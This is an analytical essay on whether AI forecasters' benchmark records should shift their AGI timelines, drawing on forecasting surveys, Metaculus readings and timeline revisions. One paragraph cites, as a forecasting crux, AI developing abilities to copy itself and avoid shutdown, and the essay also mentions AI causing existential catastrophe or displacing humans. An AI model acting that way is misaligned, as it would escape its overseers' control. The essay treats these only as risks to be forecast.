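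This is weaker evidence against the second premise than it may seem. The long-run questions were about risk, and a person can expect AGI soon and still think it will be safe. Most of the 38 questions also weren't about AI capabilities. And with so few questions, luck accounts for much of each person's score, which makes real correlations look weaker. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and long-run views would show up as 0.2.

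The AI Digest survey is more relevant because it asked about both AI benchmarks and HLMI. According to Epoch AI, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but weren't more accurate. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected HLMI later, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

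This result counts against the claim that the 2025 benchmarks vindicated short timelines. It is weak evidence about people who think AGI is many decades away, because hardly any took part. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so the survey mostly compared people who expected it soon with people who expected it slightly later. The survey also covered a year in which the median benchmark forecast was good, and a year with larger errors could have revealed a difference between the groups.

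In a third study, people judged how much short-range results should change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a spring 2023 project with 22 participants. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, whose final median estimate was a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The other half were experts concerned about AI, whose final median was 20%. Over eight weeks, both groups searched for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates the most.

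One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes.

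The sceptics and the concerned experts agreed about how capable AI would become, which benchmarks might help to predict. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned expert 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A better record of forecasting benchmark scores would do little to settle this disagreement, because it is about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

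There are two replies. First, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, no single question could be expected to close a large disagreement, because if an obvious one existed, people would already disagree less. Several results together could close more of it. Second, people may be poor at predicting how they will react to evidence. Someone who said in 2023 that AI's progress wouldn't change their view might have changed it after an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

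A longer-range test comes in 2030, when more of the XPT's questions resolve. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, and the domain experts gave 9%. If Bostrom does so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. The question can therefore strongly support only the group with shorter timelines.

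### Long timelines that fast benchmarks do not contradict

A person can predict benchmark scores perfectly and still have a long timeline. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much the scores show about progress toward AGI. If Erdil already expects AI to saturate the benchmarks soon, seeing that happen gives him no reason to change his date for AGI.

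Suppose someone thinks that AGI is 20 steps away and that AI advances one step a year, which puts AGI 20 years away. If AI turns out to advance two steps a year, AGI is 10 years away. But if the benchmarks also turn out to cover only half of what AGI requires, 40 steps remain, and AGI is 20 years away again.

Good evidence supports some adjustment of this kind. AI does much better on tasks that a computer can check than on open-ended ones, and systems have often been less useful at work than their benchmark results suggested. Forecasters who noticed this before the scores rose can reasonably hold a long timeline.

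But people who increase the distance after every surprise can never be proved wrong. Solving a famous open problem in mathematics was a popular example of what benchmarks could not measure, including among sceptics on the LEAP panel. Those who relied on that argument should either shorten their timelines or explain why research mathematics turned out to be a poor test.

One safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence would change the timeline. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. If the reported METR time horizon of about a work week in September 2026 is right, it needs only a few more doublings before AI can complete such software projects at a 50% success rate.

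Estimates of the distance can also shrink. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had lowered his estimate of the METR time horizon at which AI could replace a company's software engineers. His estimate, for 80% success, fell from three years of work to one because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if time horizons double every four months. He could not have derived this change from a forecasting record, because it concerned what the benchmark means, not how fast the score was rising.

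### Forecasters who have already corrected

A reader who shortens a timeline because of a forecaster's old misses may be correcting an error that the forecaster has already fixed. Todd's two main mistakes were placing forecasts halfway between a slow trend and a fast one, and misjudging how benchmark scores rise from a low level. He writes that he had dealt with both by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Anyone who now moves his dates earlier because of his 2025 FrontierMath forecast would be repeating a correction he has already made.

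LEAP shows how much a larger group changed its forecasts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

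The superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts had in the XPT, and they moved about twice as far, as one would expect if they were learning from their mistakes. But about three-quarters of individual participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

The superforecasters' dates also appear to have moved earlier. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in 2022 gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. LEAP's superforecasters now say 2047, but that date assumes that the panel eventually agrees AGI exists. Removing that assumption moves the experts' median from 2050 to about 2057. A similar adjustment would put the superforecasters' date in the mid-2050s, about six years earlier than in 2022 instead of 13. The two milestones are also defined differently,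 so even six years is a rough figure.

Forecasters who know that AI has beaten earlier forecasts can still correct too little. LEAP's participants knew this in spring 2026, yet before their survey had closed, a model had almost reached their median forecast for the METR time horizon at the end of the year. The most relevant errors are therefore those on forecasts made at about the same time as the timeline. A person's errors on forecasts made in 2022 are good evidence about their 2022 timeline but much weaker evidence about one they published last month.

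### How far to move a median

Suppose that a group's short-range forecasts came true in half the time it expected, and that its median for AGI is 24 years away, like LEAP's 2050. The adjustment depends on how much of the short-range error carries over to the long-range forecast:

New wait = old wait × r^t

Here r is the ratio of actual time to forecast time, 0.5 in this case, and t is the degree of transfer, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

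| Transfer | Calculation | New wait | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (t = 1) | 24 × 0.5 | 12 years | 2038 |
| Half (t = 0.5) | 24 × √0.5 | about 17 years | 2043 |
| None (t = 0) | 24 × 1 | 24 years | 2050 |

Because the full correction multiplies the timeline by 0.5, half transfer multiplies it by √0.5, or about 0.71. Multiplying by √0.5 twice has the same effect as halving once. The result is about 17 years, a year shorter than the midpoint between 12 and 24.

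The choice of t makes a difference of twelve years, and no survey has measured t. The XPT and the AI Digest survey showed no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run views, which is a reason not to assume full transfer. Zero transfer is also hard to defend, at least for people who built their timelines by extending the same trends they underestimated.

The value of r is also uncertain. In a recent set of forecasts, the milestones already reached are mostly the early ones, so a fair estimate of r has to include those still pending.

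The formula also assumes that forecasters are wrong by a constant proportion. In 2021, the Hypermind forecasters expected AI to pass 50% on the MATH benchmark in about four years, and it took about one. If their error is proportional, r is a quarter, and full transfer would cut a 24-year wait to six years. If their forecasts are instead always three years too late, the same wait would fall only to 21 years. One result can't show which rule is right, and even many short-horizon results rarely can, because the two rules give similar answers until the horizon is long.

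People use full transfer in practice. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The scenario has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the speed, the events it places at the beginning of 2027 would come about 32 months after publication instead of 21, and the whole sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

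Besides multiplying, they expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay the dates further, and AI's own contribution to research to bring them forward. Nine months later, METR's report led the same group to estimate that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months after that. A reader who had applied the 65% to every part of the scenario would have missed this, because the parts were progressing at different speeds.

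A bad record is often a better reason to widen a forecast than to shift it. A forecaster whose ranges keep missing the outcome is too confident, whether the outcomes come early or late. Halving the wait in every LEAP forecast would move the experts' middle 50% from 2039–2065 to about 2032–2045, a range half as wide. A reader who made that change because the forecasts were unreliable would end up more certain than the forecasters were.

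### Several surprises with one cause

A reader can also treat each surprise in the record as evidence about whether AI progress is fast or slow. Suppose they give fast progress a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, and think each surprising AI result is twice as likely if progress is fast. Each independent surprise then doubles the odds of fast progress. The odds start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. After four surprises they are 0.43 × 2⁴ ≈ 6.9, which is a probability of 87%.

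But if all four surprises come from one cause, they should count only once. The odds rise to 0.86, and the probability to 46%. To see what this does to a timeline, suppose the reader also thinks that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress:

| Separate causes behind the four surprises | Chance of fast progress | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
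| None counted yet | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 46% | 33% |
| 2 | 63% | 42% |
| 4 | 87% | 54% |

The reader's chance of AGI by 2030 rises by 8 percentage points if the surprises share a cause, but by 29 points if they're independent. Recent surprises are not independent. Better training methods raised scores in mathematics and programming together, and AI companies earned more partly because their models could program. But counting everything as a single surprise would be too strict, because revenue also depends on whether customers find the models worth paying for, which benchmarks don't measure.

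The same problem applies to agreement between methods. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. It does so only if the methods are based on different evidence. Researchers surveyed in 2023 and Metaculus users making forecasts that year had all just seen ChatGPT.

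The AI Futures Project's November update also uses several methods. Lifland and colleagues get a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates gives late 2027, and extending the trend in employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Two other methods give dates in 2027. Much of the data for these estimates comes from one company over about a year. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains, or if the company's recent jump was a one-off, several of the estimates will be too early for the same reason.

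On the other hand, most of the simple extrapolations ignore the possibility that AI will speed up research further as it improves, so their dates may be too late. The agreement between the methods is good evidence that the recent trend leads to 2027 or 2028 if it continues, but poor evidence that it will continue.

### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Forecasters who keep revising in one direction may have revised too little the first time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) states, "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update." A Bayesian is someone who changes their probabilities in proportion to the evidence. Forecasters who expect their AI timelines to be shorter next year therefore have a reason to shorten them now.

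Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to AGI by 2030. She thinks next year's evidence has a 70% chance of raising her forecast to 40% and a 30% chance of lowering it to 10%. Her average future forecast is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%, so she should say 31% now.

After that correction, she can still think an increase is more likely than a decrease. From 31%, she sees a 70% chance that her estimate will rise by 9 points and a 30% chance that it will fall by 21, so the expected change is zero. A run of small moves towards shorter timelines therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, if there was a real chance of a large move the other way, such as after a stall in AI progress.

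The rule applies to probabilities, not median dates, which should often drift later. Suppose a forecaster always thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year. Her median date is about 6.6 years away. If a year passes without AGI, her median is still 6.6 years away, so it has moved a year later even though she has learned only that AGI didn't arrive that year.

Metaculus shows the effect of this drift. These are readings of the median for its stronger "general AI" question:

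| Reading | Median | Middle 50% of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | – |

In early 2025 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by October 2026, and it didn't. If someone had kept that forecast and learned only this, their new median would be roughly 2033 or 2034, because half of the remaining 75% fell before then. The actual median is back where it was in early 2025, about three or four years earlier than that, so the users have, on balance, seen evidence of faster progress than they expected.

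Metaculus users changed direction along the way, and by the autumn of 2025 they had pushed their date more than three years later. Some of the well-known forecasters that FutureSearch follows also changed direction. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the group moved their dates earlier. During 2025 several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Their definitions of AGI are only roughly the same, but each person is compared with their own earlier forecast.

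Forecasters moved their timelines earlier in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 several moved theirs later and only one moved earlier. This history doesn't fit the idea that forecasters are always too slow and always revise in the same direction. It suggests that some of them react to the same news at the same time, perhaps too strongly.

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed revisions. In April 2026, it moved Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published a faster trend and new models had kept up with it, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

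Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was the largest reason for the last change. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland's group took this to mean that AI had multiplied the speed of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

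A result with a 4% chance under the model can mean that the model is right and something unlikely happened, or that the model is wrong. The group considered both explanations. When they kept the model and selected only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required AI's effect in May to match an estimate of 1.2 times, the dates became later because that estimate implied slower growth. They also looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

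*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with the direction of these changes but argues that people should have made many of them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. This criticism is fair to people who privately believed the companies but waited to say so until it seemed acceptable. It is less fair to people who doubted the companies, because company leaders had a poor record of meeting their own deadlines, and an estimate by an outside group with access to internal data is better evidence than an announcement.

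Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small change in the rate of acceleration can move a predicted date a long way. The group's median moved by a year or more because of one report, which put the new speed at 1.3 to 3 times the old one. A later measurement near the bottom of that range could move the median back.

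### Slowing AI down on purpose

A record of benchmark forecasts also can't show how likely people are to slow AI development deliberately, even if it shows exactly how fast AI improves when companies compete freely. No government or group of companies imposed a long, general pause during the years the scored forecasts covered, so those forecasts were never tested against one.

The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecast, while Metaculus users predict when the system will actually arrive, so they have to allow for one. They list strong American regulation and a war over Taiwan among the things that could change the date. This difference may explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2030, although the milestones differ too.

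Assuming that nobody slows down AI development can change a forecast a lot. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if governments or companies do. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The person's median is before the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, but after 2027 once the chance of a slowdown is included, and a newspaper could report either as their timeline.

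A slowdown is also more likely if AI looks close to a dangerous level, so the two parts of the estimate aren't independent. Faster progress brings the technical date nearer but also gives governments more reason to act. The forecasts can also make a slowdown more likely. Lifland and colleagues argue that their dates make it urgent for the whole industry to pause, and then for governments to reach an international agreement. If people take that advice, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher even though the forecast was a good estimate of what would otherwise have happened.

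Graders would then have to treat the forecast as untested, because its condition had failed. They would also need to decide what "substantial" means. A two-year international pause would clearly qualify, but if one company delayed one model by a few months and the milestone arrived in early 2028, the forecasters and their critics could both claim to be right.
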